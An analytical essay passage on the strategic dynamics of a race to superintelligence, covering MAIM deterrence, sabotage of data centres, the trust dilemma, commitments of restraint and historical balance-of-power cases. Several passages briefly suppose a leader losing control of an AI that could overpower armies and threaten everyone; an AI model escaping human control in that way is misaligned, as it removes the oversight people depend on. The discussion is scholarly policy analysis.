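In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, apply similar reasoning to AI. They think superintelligence could give a state one of two levels of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could use new cyberweapons or drones to subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence remained intact. If it had a "strategic monopoly", it could also overcome their nuclear forces and impose its will on them.

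The leader might lose control of its AI, which could then threaten everyone, or keep control and dominate its rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect states to sabotage any project that seems likely to produce a monopoly, and expect the prospect of sabotage to discourage such projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

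The sabotage could escalate from covert operations that spoil a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell one another in advance how they would escalate, so that neither side mistakes a limited attack for the start of a general war. They also recommend building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see enough of what happens inside them to distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial service.

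*Superintelligence Strategy* claims that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in", because sabotage is relatively easy, but elsewhere it says only that states are approaching that situation. The claim is more plausible as a description of what states could do than of what they intend. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr finds no sign that either the US or Chinese government is thinking this way yet. American officials assume that they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

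Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, also objects to the comparison with the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that they used the parallel to explain the idea and that their argument doesn't depend on it. They think that American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a closer comparison, and that MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can set up something more stable and easier to verify.

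The Iranian case is less encouraging for a follower than Hendrycks and colleagues suggest, because the United States is far stronger than Iran, which has no nuclear weapons. They also mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, when China was much weaker, but decided against an attack. In both cases, the leader wanted to keep a weaker state from catching up. Under MAIM, a follower would have to stop a leader, which could hit back harder.

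### Whether rivals could see a breakthrough coming

A state can stop a rival's project in time only if it knows how far along the project is. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that neither the United States nor China could be sure of this. Spies and satellites can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are harder to see. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, senior officials from the outgoing and incoming American administrations said it had surprised them.

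Progress may also come in bursts that end before an intelligence agency understands them. The United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories to watch, some of them spread over several sites. A spy who can measure a rival's progress can probably also steal its methods, so each side would tighten its security and might spread false reports that it was further behind than it was.

Arnold fears that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake it for a rush towards superintelligence, or that they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing. Both mistakes are hard to avoid when real emergencies are rare. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any year that a rival is on the verge of a breakthrough, and that an agency detects 90% of real cases but raises a false alarm in 10% of ordinary years. Only about 16% of its alarms would then be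 real. A government that attacked at every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, and one that waited for better evidence might act too late.

Each side also knows that the other has this problem. If China thinks the United States may attack because of a false alarm, it has a reason to attack first, and the United States can foresee that.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information makes conflict more likely, but say that this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They argue that states will spy on one another's AI projects and prepare to disrupt them anyway, so it is better for states to discuss openly what would provoke an attack. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that abandoning MAIM would remove the danger, but it doesn't show that MAIM would prevent the mistakes Arnold describes. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on data centre inspections and ways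 of verifying where chips are to prevent those mistakes, and governments have yet to adopt these measures.

David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that once AI systems can do AI research by themselves, they might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that states could agree to act at an earlier stage if development turned out to be faster.

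### Whether the threat would work

Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, doubted that states would carry out the threat. As Mazarr recounts, they argued that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons, and that neither would start a war on such uncertain intelligence. If the two countries did adopt MAIM, they argued, the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each watching the other in a state close to paranoia.

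Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a saboteur doesn't have to destroy everything. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that their owners cannot easily put them underground. Security at most laboratories is lax. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. A delay of that length might be enough to prevent a monopoly. Epoch AI estimates that American developers lead China by seven months on average, so sabotage that delayed them by that long would eliminate their lead if Chinese developers kept going at the same pace.

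Still, the attacks a government would be most willing to make are probably not the ones that would do the most damage. A covert cyberattack carries little risk of war, but the victim may recover within weeks. Missile strikes on data centres would do more lasting harm, so a nuclear-armed victim would be more likely to respond with force.

Even a credible threat of sabotage may not deter a state from pursuing a project. Rehman and his colleagues pointed out that a state loses much the same thing whether it gives up its project or its rivals sabotage it. If a project costs 1 and success would be worth 20, the project is worth attempting unless the chance of successful sabotage is above 95%. A smaller chance would deter a leading state only if it expected something worse than losing its investment.

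Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to go ahead. Such a state would have to spend money protecting its data centres instead of on research, and it might choose less alarming methods. If it refused all inspection and kept building after several limited attacks, its rivals would know what it intended and could consider stronger measures. This reply concedes a good deal, because it describes sabotage more as a way to slow a leader down than to deter one, although slowing the leader may be all the follower needs.

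"Superintelligence Strategy" says that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) does not depend on the victim knowing who attacked it, since the risk of sabotage alone can discourage a project. That fits badly with the paper's idea that early, limited attacks would express a rival's growing alarm, because an attack that engineers mistake for a software fault delays the project without warning anyone.

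### Red lines

Several critics complain that nobody has said exactly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that *Superintelligence Strategy* does name one trigger, an "intelligence recursion", in which a large number of AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. They concede that a vague threshold such as "AGI" would be useless, but they don't think a threat has to be precise. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested the limit. Courts also enforce laws that require people to behave "reasonably".

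These comparisons involve events that other people can see. If a cyberattack shuts down a country's power grid, everyone knows it has happened, even if they disagree about how to respond. The automation of research, by contrast, happens gradually and inside a company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that its early stages may have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. A rival would have to distinguish a laboratory where people still make the important decisions from one where they no longer do, and the two might look the same from outside.

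### If the computers are scattered

Sabotage would become harder if developers no longer needed a few enormous data centres. Suppose a project runs at 20 equal sites and an attacker has an independent 80% chance of disabling each. On average four sites would survive, leaving the project with a fifth of its computing power. The leader could lose its advantage as a result. But the attacker would have only about a 1% chance of disabling all 20 sites, and would have to attack every one of them, perhaps in several countries.

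Hendrycks and Khoja would like states not to harden their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Mazarr instead recommends a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States would hide, disperse and defend its AI systems so that nobody could hope to disable them, and would promise not to attack anyone else's.

The worked example helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose sabotage reduces the follower's payoff by 0.05 in each period and reliably stops the leader from pulling ahead, so they keep dividing the prize equally. The follower then gets 0.45 in each period, worth 4.5 in total, compared with 4 from war. If the leader protects its data centres so well that sabotage no longer works, the follower must again choose between war, worth 4, and letting the leader pull ahead, worth 1. A leader that makes itself safe from sabotage may therefore make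 war more likely if its rivals expect a sudden shift in power.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to come gradually, through many small steps and earlier in some fields than in others, and he thinks many of its discoveries will take years to test and manufacture. On his view, a country that is behind never faces a single moment when it must fight or lose everything, and protecting data centres is a sensible precaution. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could put one country far ahead of its rivals. The choice between the two strategies depends largely on who is right. Mazarr admits that it also depends on what governments believe, since a state that wrongly expects a sudden shift may still attack.

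### The Manhattan Trap

Some people in the United States conclude from the same fears that their country should build superintelligence first, with a programme like the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing undermines itself. It assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and well informed enough to know this. But if both assumptions are true, a rival will see an American project as a threat to its survival and may attack before the project is finished.

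Katzke and Futerman find only three ways in which a race might avoid a serious risk of war:

1. The rival doesn't realise what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
2. The United States keeps its progress secret. This is unlikely, because the project would need vast data centres and a great deal of electricity.
3. The rival thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the leader has no time to spare for making its AI safe.

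Spying creates a similar difficulty, because the United States gains little by racing if China can steal its research, and China has more reason to attack if it can't. Gathering the whole project in one secure place would make the research harder to steal but the site easier to bomb.

The third case is a problem for Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument in *Situational Awareness* that a comfortable lead would allow the United States to slow down and give up some of that lead to work on safety. A wider lead gives the leader more time to be careful, but it also gives followers more reason to attack. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumes that China would let the United States reach superintelligence, and that the United States could then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses.

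The second danger in Katzke and Futerman's argument is that the leader will lose control of its AI. They don't estimate how likely this is, but they think it is more likely if the assumptions behind the case for racing are true. An AI system could overpower every army and every rival system only if it had improved very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. The third danger is that the few people in charge of such a system would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

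### Two ways to describe the race

People who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates this view with a state that gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only its rival races. The paper then disputes this ranking. It argues that racing alone is worth less than it seems, because the winner still risks a preventive war and the loss of control over its own AI, and may not be able to dominate the losers. Racing also makes the rival more likely to race.

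If racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, the situation is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma and illustrate it with values like these, which show what one state gets:

| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It holds back | 10 | 0 |
| It races | 2 | 1 |

A state in this position wants to hold back if its rival holds back, and to race if its rival races. If q is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10q and racing is worth 1 + q. The state should therefore hold back if q is more than 1/9, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think states could trust each other even with far from perfect ways of checking whether the other is holding back.

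The result depends heavily on the payoff of 0 for being dominated, which makes domination hardly worse than a race. If that payoff were −50, the state should hold back only if it was at least 86% sure that its rival would too. Katzke and Futerman would reply that a race may end in war or extinction, which are just as bad as domination. But a government may think it could survive a race. In their own example, a state will build superintelligence if it sees a 10% chance that doing so ends in disaster and a 20% chance that its rival will build it otherwise.

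The argument is therefore strong against someone who accepts both premises and thinks a race would be very dangerous for the winner. It is weaker against someone who expects a smaller military advantage, but that person also has less reason to race.

### How a leader could show restraint

A leader that wants to avoid a preventive attack could try to solve the commitment problem by convincing others that it would not use its advantage to destroy their independence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might do this. They doubt that a decisive strategic advantage is possible, but rivals might fear one anyway.

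In one model, a leader is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival can't tell which. Before gaining its advantage, the leader promises restraint and will suffer a penalty if it breaks that promise. The promise is believable only if the penalty is at least as large as what an aggressive leader would gain from domination. For example, if domination is worth 100 and the penalty is 30, an aggressive leader will make the promise, break it once it is strong enough, and still be 70 better off.

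Spending 30 in advance as a sign of good faith doesn't help either, because an aggressive leader would willingly spend it too. It has even more to gain than a restrained leader from avoiding an attack in the meantime.

Ordinary penalties for breaking a promise also deter the leading country less as it grows stronger. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, other states may no longer be able to punish the country, and a financial penalty that seems enormous today might be trivial once AI has made the country far richer. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which the people in office may change, or may become more aggressive when they see that domination is within reach.

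Proposed measures that the United States could begin soon include writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI systems should behave, appointing officials with a record of restraint, reducing the secrecy around new weapons, and requiring consultation with Congress before a first strike. The wording of a consultation requirement would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations by members of the armed forces that lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. New rules for weapons designed by AI could also alarm a rival by suggesting that such weapons were on the way.

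Other proposals are more speculative. The leader could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, so that the host could destroy the chips if the leader attacked someone. The leader could also build weapons that fire only after an enemy attack, or link its military data centres to a switch that cuts their power if it strikes first. Like MAIM, these proposals leave the leader open to harm, but here the leader chooses this vulnerability. Patell and Guest see many ways to cheat. The leader might seize the chips by force, feed the weapons false signs of an attack, or secretly build other weapons without the restrictions.

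If a rival is sure both that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and that it means to use it, Patell and Guest think these measures would probably not reassure it completely. But rivals are rarely so sure, and restraint may then need to achieve much less. Return to the follower that can get 4 by fighting. Suppose that it receives the whole prize today and half of it in every later period, unless the leader succeeds in gaining an overwhelming advantage and then takes everything. If s is the probability that this happens, waiting is worth

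1 + 4.5(1 − s)

and the follower fights only if s is more than a third. If it thinks the leader has a 60% chance of success and would then be 70% likely to take everything, s is 42% and it fights. If it comes to believe that the leader would be only 50% likely to do so, s falls to 30% and it waits. The leader has not proved that it can be trusted, but it has avoided a war.

### Whether fear of attack restrains a leader

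Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that states would start a preventive war over AI. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. The two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

In the worked example, a war that left the follower with only 0.03 of the prize in each period would be worth 0.3 in total. Sharing the prize equally for one more period and then losing everything would be worth more, at 0.5. If nuclear retaliation would be that destructive, the prospect of a monopoly isn't enough to make a rational follower attack.

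On the other hand, they point out that the United States risked a nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. A government might run a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was improving itself very quickly. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might expect to win. And many of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, where China and the United States might already end up fighting. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who were behind regularly used force, though players in a game don't have to live with the results.

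Whether the threat of sabotage restrains a leader depends as much on how the leader responds as on the follower's willingness to attack. The leader could open its data centres to inspection and avoid the most alarming kinds of research, or it could work faster and more secretly. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr noted that a state which reached superintelligence before anyone attacked could then prevent the attack. A leader therefore has more reason to hurry the closer it believes it is to that point. Fear of sabotage is more likely to restrain a leader whose project still needs years of visible construction than one that expects to finish in a few weeks.

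Talk of a race to superintelligence could also start one. Rendall and colleagues see little evidence that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy and strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. In their view, the talk of a race comes mainly from Americans, many of them in the technology industry. If that talk convinced China that the United States was seeking a monopoly, China might begin to race or prepare to attack, and Americans would take either response as proof that they had been right.

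The danger may be greatest from states that can't compete. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country such as Russia, which has nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leading projects or stealing their best models. China could answer an American lead by catching up, but Russia would have fewer ways to protect itself and so more reason to use force while it still could.

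## Whether states combine against the strongest

A country that cannot stop a leader by itself can look for others in the same position. Between 1805 and 1809 Napoleon defeated Austria, Prussia and Russia, mostly one at a time. In 1813 all three fought him together, with British money, and drove him out of Germany. Many international relations theorists think states usually respond in something like this way when one of them grows too strong. They call this balancing, meaning arming or allying against the strongest actor.

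### Why power should create opposition

The best-known version of the theory comes from Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz starts from anarchy, which he, like Hirshleifer, takes to mean the absence of a ruler. No higher authority will rescue a state if its neighbours attack, so each state has to look after its own survival. A state may want much more than survival, but it can't pursue other goals unless it survives. A state that becomes strong enough can subordinate all the others, so they have reason to stop it before it reaches that point. They can build up their own armies and economies and copy the leader's methods (internal balancing), or they can form an alliance (external balancing).

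A balance of power can form even if no government wants one. The blog post *Balancing and the balance of power, part 1* explains that states that ignore their relative power become marginal, so those that still matter are the ones that paid attention to it. Waltz contrasts states with politicians competing to lead a party. Once one candidate looks sure to win, the others quickly support him, because they may get a job and losing does not endanger them. A state that helps the strongest to win may lose its independence, so Waltz expects states to join the weaker side if they are free to choose.

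The Cold War does not fit very well with the idea that states combine against the strongest. The American economy was much larger than the Soviet one, but Britain, France and most of their neighbours allied with the United States. Stephen Walt argues in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, and that strength is only one part of a threat. The others are how near a state is, how well its forces can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. The Soviet Union was weaker than the United States, but it was much closer to Western Europe and had an army in Germany.

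Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth (2007), in *The Balance of Power in World History*, object that allying with the strongest state against a dangerous neighbour is bandwagoning, or siding with the strong, because it does nothing to stop the strongest state from dominating everyone. Japan's alliance with the United States is balancing by Walt's definition, because it protects Japan from China, but bandwagoning by theirs. Their definition is better for judging whether concentrated power limits itself. If Walt is right about why states form alliances, a leading state that seems distant and friendly may gain followers as it grows stronger.

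John Mearsheimer is more confident that something will stop a leading state. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he argues that great powers want as much power as they can get, but that none can dominate the whole world without clear nuclear superiority, meaning the ability to devastate its rivals without fear of retaliation. The main obstacle is water, because an army can march into a neighbouring country, but it is very hard to land one across an ocean on territory that another great power defends. A state can realistically hope, at most, to dominate its own region, as the United States does.

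Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would provide a way to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, which is close to Mearsheimer's exception. Oceans would also be less of an obstacle to a leading state that attacked mainly with software, though it would still have to cross them to occupy territory.

### A coalition that nobody wants to pay for

Followers may all want a coalition and still not form one. Suppose a leader has a strength of 10, three followers have 6 each, and the stronger side always wins. Any two followers can then stop the leader. Each follower values independence at 100 and loses 30 by joining the coalition.

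If all three states join against the leader, each ends up with 70. If only two join, they still get 70 each, but the third gets 100 without contributing anything. If only one joins, the leader conquers all three, and the one that resisted also loses the 30 it contributed.

An agreement among all three followers is unstable because each would do better by leaving the work to the other two. This is called free-riding, or buck-passing when the work is confronting a dangerous rival. Two followers can form a stable coalition while the third stays out, since either member would lose its independence by leaving. But having nobody resist is also stable, because one follower can't change the outcome alone.

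Each follower therefore has to guess what the others will do. If it thinks each of the other two will join with probability q, the chance that exactly one of them joins is 2q(1 − q). Only then does its own decision make a difference, so joining is worth the cost if

100 × 2q(1 − q) > 30

This is true when q is between about 18% and 82%. If q is lower, resistance looks hopeless, and if q is higher, the follower's help looks unnecessary.

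The problem changes as the leader gets stronger.

| Leader's strength | Followers needed | When joining is worth the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Two | If each of the others is 18% to 82% likely to join |
| 15 | Three | If each of the others is more than 55% likely to join |
| 20 | More than three | Never |

At a strength of 15, only a coalition of all three followers threatens the leader, so none of them can leave the work to the others, but a single refusal makes the coalition fail. At 20, the followers would lose even if they all joined.

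In practice, some followers are more exposed than others. Kaufman and colleagues note that realists expect a leader's neighbours to resist first, because they are the most likely victims and can fight on their own ground. More distant states can leave the resistance to them. Some strategists recommend this as policy. Defense Priorities (2024), an American think tank, describes a strategy of restraint under which the United States would leave this task to regional states and save its own resources.

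### How a leader divides its opponents

In the first version of the example, the leader could also promise two of the followers their independence if they let it conquer the third. If it could use everything it conquered, it would then have a strength of 16 against their combined 12, and they could no longer make it keep its promise. Each might still accept the offer if it expected the other to.

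In 1805 Prussia was preparing to join the war against Napoleon, but after he beat Austria and Russia at Austerlitz that December, it allied with him in exchange for Hanover. He destroyed the Prussian army ten months later.

A state may also join the strong out of greed. In *Bandwagoning for Profit*, Randall Schweller argues that theorists who see bandwagoning only as surrender to a threat overlook states that want a share of the winnings. Italy, for example, declared war on France in June 1940, when Germany had almost beaten the French.

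Weaker states may also disagree about which state is the danger. Around 201 BC several smaller states in the eastern Mediterranean, including Rhodes and Pergamon, asked Rome for help against Macedon, which was closer and seemed more threatening. Rome defeated Macedon, abolished its monarchy in 168 BC, and went on to dominate the states that had asked for help. They had balanced against the wrong power, though this was much harder to see at the time.

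### Evidence from earlier systems

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe. Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV, Napoleon and Germany in both world wars all met large opposing alliances, and none managed to keep control of the continent. Waltz claimed that balancing had happened "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", so Kaufman and colleagues tested the theory on systems outside modern Europe. Their eight case studies, two of which concern Rome, cover these systems:

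| System | Period | Dominant power |
|---|---|---|
| Middle East | 900–600 BC | Assyria |
| Greece and Persia | Fifth century BC | Persia, but not over mainland Greece |
| Mediterranean | From about 200 BC | Rome |
| India | 600–232 BC | The Maurya empire |
| China | Until 221 BC | Qin |
| The Americas | AD 1400–1800 | Aztecs and Incas, then European empires |
| East Asia | AD 1300–1900 | China |

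They define hegemony as one state's effective control over another's foreign policy, and then ask how much of a system a state controls in this way. They classify a system as mainly hierarchical if a single state dominates most of it politically and militarily. Rome therefore counts as a hegemon even though it never controlled the Parthian empire or most of the German tribes.

Wohlforth, Kaufman, Little and six colleagues write that, by this standard, the outcome was hegemony "over and over again". That alone would refute a theory that predicts balance, so they also looked at whether states had tried to balance, by allying against the rising power or copying its methods. *Testing Balance-of-Power Theory in World History* (2007), which summarises the findings, concludes that these are inconsistent with any general tendency towards balance.

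The rise of Qin in China shows several of these failures. From the middle of the fourth century BC, Qin reorganised its government so that it could tax and conscript more of its people. Its rivals allied against it several times, but Qin broke up these alliances with bribes, threats and separate deals. One of its ministers advised befriending distant states and attacking nearby ones. Qin conquered its last six rivals between 230 and 221 BC. The most distant, Qi, stayed out of the fighting while the other five fell, and surrendered when Qin invaded.

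Wohlforth and colleagues found that hegemony was likely when the leading state could govern what it conquered, so that each conquest made it stronger, and no new great power could enter the system from outside. In the three-follower example, the first condition determines what happens after the leader conquers one follower. If the conquered people resist so well that the leader gains only 1 in strength, it has 11, and the remaining two followers can still stop it with their combined strength of 12.

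Europe often failed to meet the second condition. Britain, Russia and later the United States, all at the edge of the European system or outside it, repeatedly joined the wars against the strongest continental power. Today every great power is part of one worldwide system, so there is no outside power left to join a coalition against the strongest.

These cases refute the claim that balancing always works. They are weaker evidence about how often it would work now, because modern nationalism makes conquered people harder to govern than most of Assyria's or Qin's subjects were. The results also depend on how the system's boundaries are drawn. Rome dominated the Mediterranean, but it would look much less dominant in a system that included Persia and India. Still, Nexon (2009) reviewed four books on the subject in *The Balance of Power in the Balance* and also concluded that the evidence is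 against the view that balance is the normal condition of international politics.

Levy and Thompson (2010), in *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, found that over the past five centuries European states often formed alliances against the strongest land power in Europe, but much less often against the leading sea power in the world. When sea power became more concentrated, alliances against the leading sea power became fewer and smaller, while alliances with it became more common. Levy and Thompson explain the difference between land and sea by arguing that a land power threatens to take its neighbours' territory, whereas a sea power is more interested in access to markets.

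If a leader in technology sold its products to everyone and took no territory, many states might prefer buying from it to opposing it, and they could become dependent on it without feeling threatened. If it used the same technology to conquer a neighbour, it would alarm other states much sooner.

### The long American lead

After the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, the United States had no equal. *Unrest Assured* (2011) recounts that most scholars in the 1990s expected this to be brief. Waltz thought other great powers would soon appear and called the situation unnatural.

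Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that unipolarity would be durable and peaceful because a large enough lead makes balancing futile. The bottom row of the table of followers shows this case. A state that cannot make a difference even with allies has no reason to try, so beyond a certain point a leader faces less opposition as its power grows.

Wohlforth also doubted that the total strength of possible allies was a good measure of what they could do together, because three states with separate governments and armies are less effective than one state with the same resources. Geography made a coalition even less likely. France, Germany and the Soviet Union had all frightened the states next to them, whereas two oceans separate the United States from the other great powers. Those powers are close to one another, so if one of them armed against the United States,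 its neighbours would probably worry before the United States did. In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2008) developed the threshold argument and concluded that fear of a counterbalancing coalition no longer constrained the United States.

Waltz answered that the theory predicts that a balance will return, but not when. This makes the theory hard to refute, and it is little comfort to a state that may lose its independence in the meantime. Christopher Layne had been more specific, predicting in 1993 that new great powers would end American dominance between 2000 and 2010. In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), he argued that states were already resisting in ways that did not look like a traditional alliance. One was "leash-slipping", in which a state that does not expect an American attack still builds up its own forces so that it can act without American permission.

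The rise of China supports Layne more than Wohlforth, although it came later than Layne expected. Scholars still disagree about whether unipolarity has ended. Brooks and Wohlforth maintain that the United States is the only pole. In a reply, the Cato Institute points out that the United States struggles to meet its commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time, despite a defence budget of nearly $1 trillion. The United States is also recruiting India, Japan and others against China, which it would hardly need to do if it dominated the world alone. Motin (2024), in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, counts three great powers: the United States, China and Russia.

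China became a rival without a coalition. Its economy grew for decades, largely through trade with the countries it now competes with, which let it afford a much larger military. Internal balancing of this kind has no free-rider problem, because the state that pays for the weapons also controls them. But only a very large state can become a rival alone, and doing so takes a long time.

Nuclear weapons may also help explain why states have not formed an alliance against the United States. *American power preponderance and the nuclear revolution* (2009) argues that they would strengthen Brooks and Wohlforth's explanation. A state with a second-strike capability can deter an invasion on its own, so it has less need for allies, and any attempt to overthrow the leading state by force could destroy everyone involved. The lack of balancing may therefore mean that states feel safe rather than that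 they have given up. If a new technology made their nuclear forces vulnerable, they would suddenly need allies just when the leading state was hardest to resist.

### Soft balancing

In 2005 the political scientists Robert Pape and T. V. Paul each argued that states were resisting the United States through soft balancing, which uses diplomacy, international institutions and economic policy to delay or obstruct the strongest state without challenging its military superiority. Pape's examples include denying that state the use of territory. In March 2003 the Turkish parliament refused to let American troops invade Iraq from Turkey, and France, Germany and Russia opposed the war at the United Nations.

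The United States invaded from Kuwait that month anyway. Pape thought soft balancing could still matter, because it makes it harder for the leader to act and gives states practice in working together, which might prepare them for a military alliance if the leader became more dangerous.

Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander say this is ordinary diplomatic friction under a new name. Brooks and Wohlforth add that states had other reasons for what they did. Most Turks opposed the war, and their government worried about its effect on the Kurdish regions on both sides of the border. A state that opposes one policy for such reasons is not necessarily trying to limit the leading state's power in general.

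The objection is right about motives, but a refusal can limit a leader whatever the reason for it. The effect depends on whether the leader needs what others refuse to give it. American troops who could not cross Turkey had to go through Kuwait instead, but a leader that needs chipmaking machines from a single foreign company may have no alternative.

### What speed changes

States such as Prussia and Qi lost because they waited, and fast-moving technology would leave less time to wait. In the earlier example, the leader has a strength of 10 and the three followers have 18 between them. If the leader's strength doubles every four months and theirs every eight, the leader overtakes all three combined after about seven months. If the followers take two years to agree on a coalition, they will have a combined strength of 144 against the leader's 640.

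The other great powers, Britain, Russia, Prussia and Austria, did not all fight France at the same time until about twenty years into the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars. They could fail several times and try again because France did not become many times stronger between one coalition and the next. If a technological leader did grow that fast, its rivals would have only one or two chances to combine against it.

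States could save time by agreeing in advance what they will do. They could also act without a coalition, for example by sabotaging the leader's project. But all the others would benefit from the sabotage and only the saboteur would risk retaliation, so each state has a reason to hope that another will do it.

### Pooling research

Followers can combine their research as well as their armies. Sharing research is easier in one respect, because a state can give an ally a design and still use it itself. During the Second World War, Britain gave the United States its best radar technology and sent scientists to help build the atomic bomb.

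How much followers gain from pooling their ideas depends on how much their knowledge overlaps. Suppose the leader has 100 secret ideas and each of three followers has discovered 50 of them. Pooling adds nothing if they all discovered the same 50, but gives them about 88 if each discovered a random half. States that have worked on different problems therefore gain most from sharing. Pooling computing power would help even if they all knew the same things, since they could stop repeating one another's experiments and train one large model together.

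Airbus is an encouraging example for those trying to catch up with a leader. French and German companies founded it in 1970, with British and later Spanish partners, because none of them could compete alone with the American aircraft makers. It first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003, after 33 years and a great deal of government support. A leader whose technology improved tenfold every few years, as Boeing's did not, would probably be harder to catch.

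Sharing research also strengthens a partner that may later become a rival. The United States and Britain worked on the atomic bomb together during the war, but in 1946 the United States stopped sharing most of its nuclear research, and Britain had to build its own bomb. Partners in an AI project would similarly worry about who would control the finished system. The countries best placed to pool their research against an American lead, such as Britain, Japan and France, are also American allies, and the United States could offer each of them access to American AI in return for staying out of the pool.

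## People whom rivalry does not protect

Followers that arm themselves or pool their research do so to protect themselves, and have no particular reason to protect anyone else. In September 1898 an Anglo-Egyptian army under Herbert Kitchener fought the Mahdist state at Omdurman in Sudan. With machine guns, artillery and modern rifles, Kitchener's soldiers killed more than 10,000 people and lost about 50. He then sailed up the Nile to Fashoda, where a French officer, Jean-Baptiste Marchand, had arrived with fewer than 200 men to claim the area for France. Kitchener could easily have destroyed them too, but an attack might have started a war with France. The two officers left the matter to their governments, which were disputing only which European state would dominate Sudan, and France eventually withdrew.

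### Rivals that conquered the world

The states that kept Louis XIV and Napoleon from ruling Europe came to rule most of the rest of the world. Caltech's *Why Did Western Europe Dominate the Globe?* notes that Europe has about 8% of the world's land, but Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80% of the world between 1492 and 1914. Publishers Weekly's review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, by the economic historian Philip Hoffman, gives his figure of 84% for 1914, which includes countries ruled by descendants of Europeans, such as the United States.

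Hoffman argues in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* that rivalry within Europe helped to cause Europe's conquests. Gunpowder came from China, and armies in Asia and the Middle East used it expertly, but by the eighteenth century Europeans had the best gunpowder weapons. Such weapons suit conquest far from home because, as Hoffman told Caltech Magazine in *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016), they allow "a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence".

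Philip Hoffman does not think competition alone explains Europe's lead in military technology, since other regions also had frequent wars. In his account, western Europe's rulers were in a winner-take-all tournament, in which spending more on fighting raised a ruler's chance of victory. They spent heavily on guns and warships, learned from using them, and copied whatever worked for their enemies.

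The simplest contest of this kind shows why the rivals had to be fairly evenly matched. Suppose two rulers fight over a prize worth P, each one's chance of winning is his share of the total military effort, and a unit of effort costs them c₁ and c₂. If each does the best he can given what the other does, then

total effort = P / (c₁ + c₂)

If the prize is 100 and each ruler pays 1 per unit of effort, their total effort is 50. If taxes are harder to raise and each pays 2 per unit, total effort falls to 25. If one pays 1 and the other pays 9, total effort is only 10, and the weaker ruler wins one time in ten and gains 1 on average. He will stay out of the contest if there is a fixed cost of more than 1 to keep an army of any size, and the stronger ruler will then have no rival to outspend.

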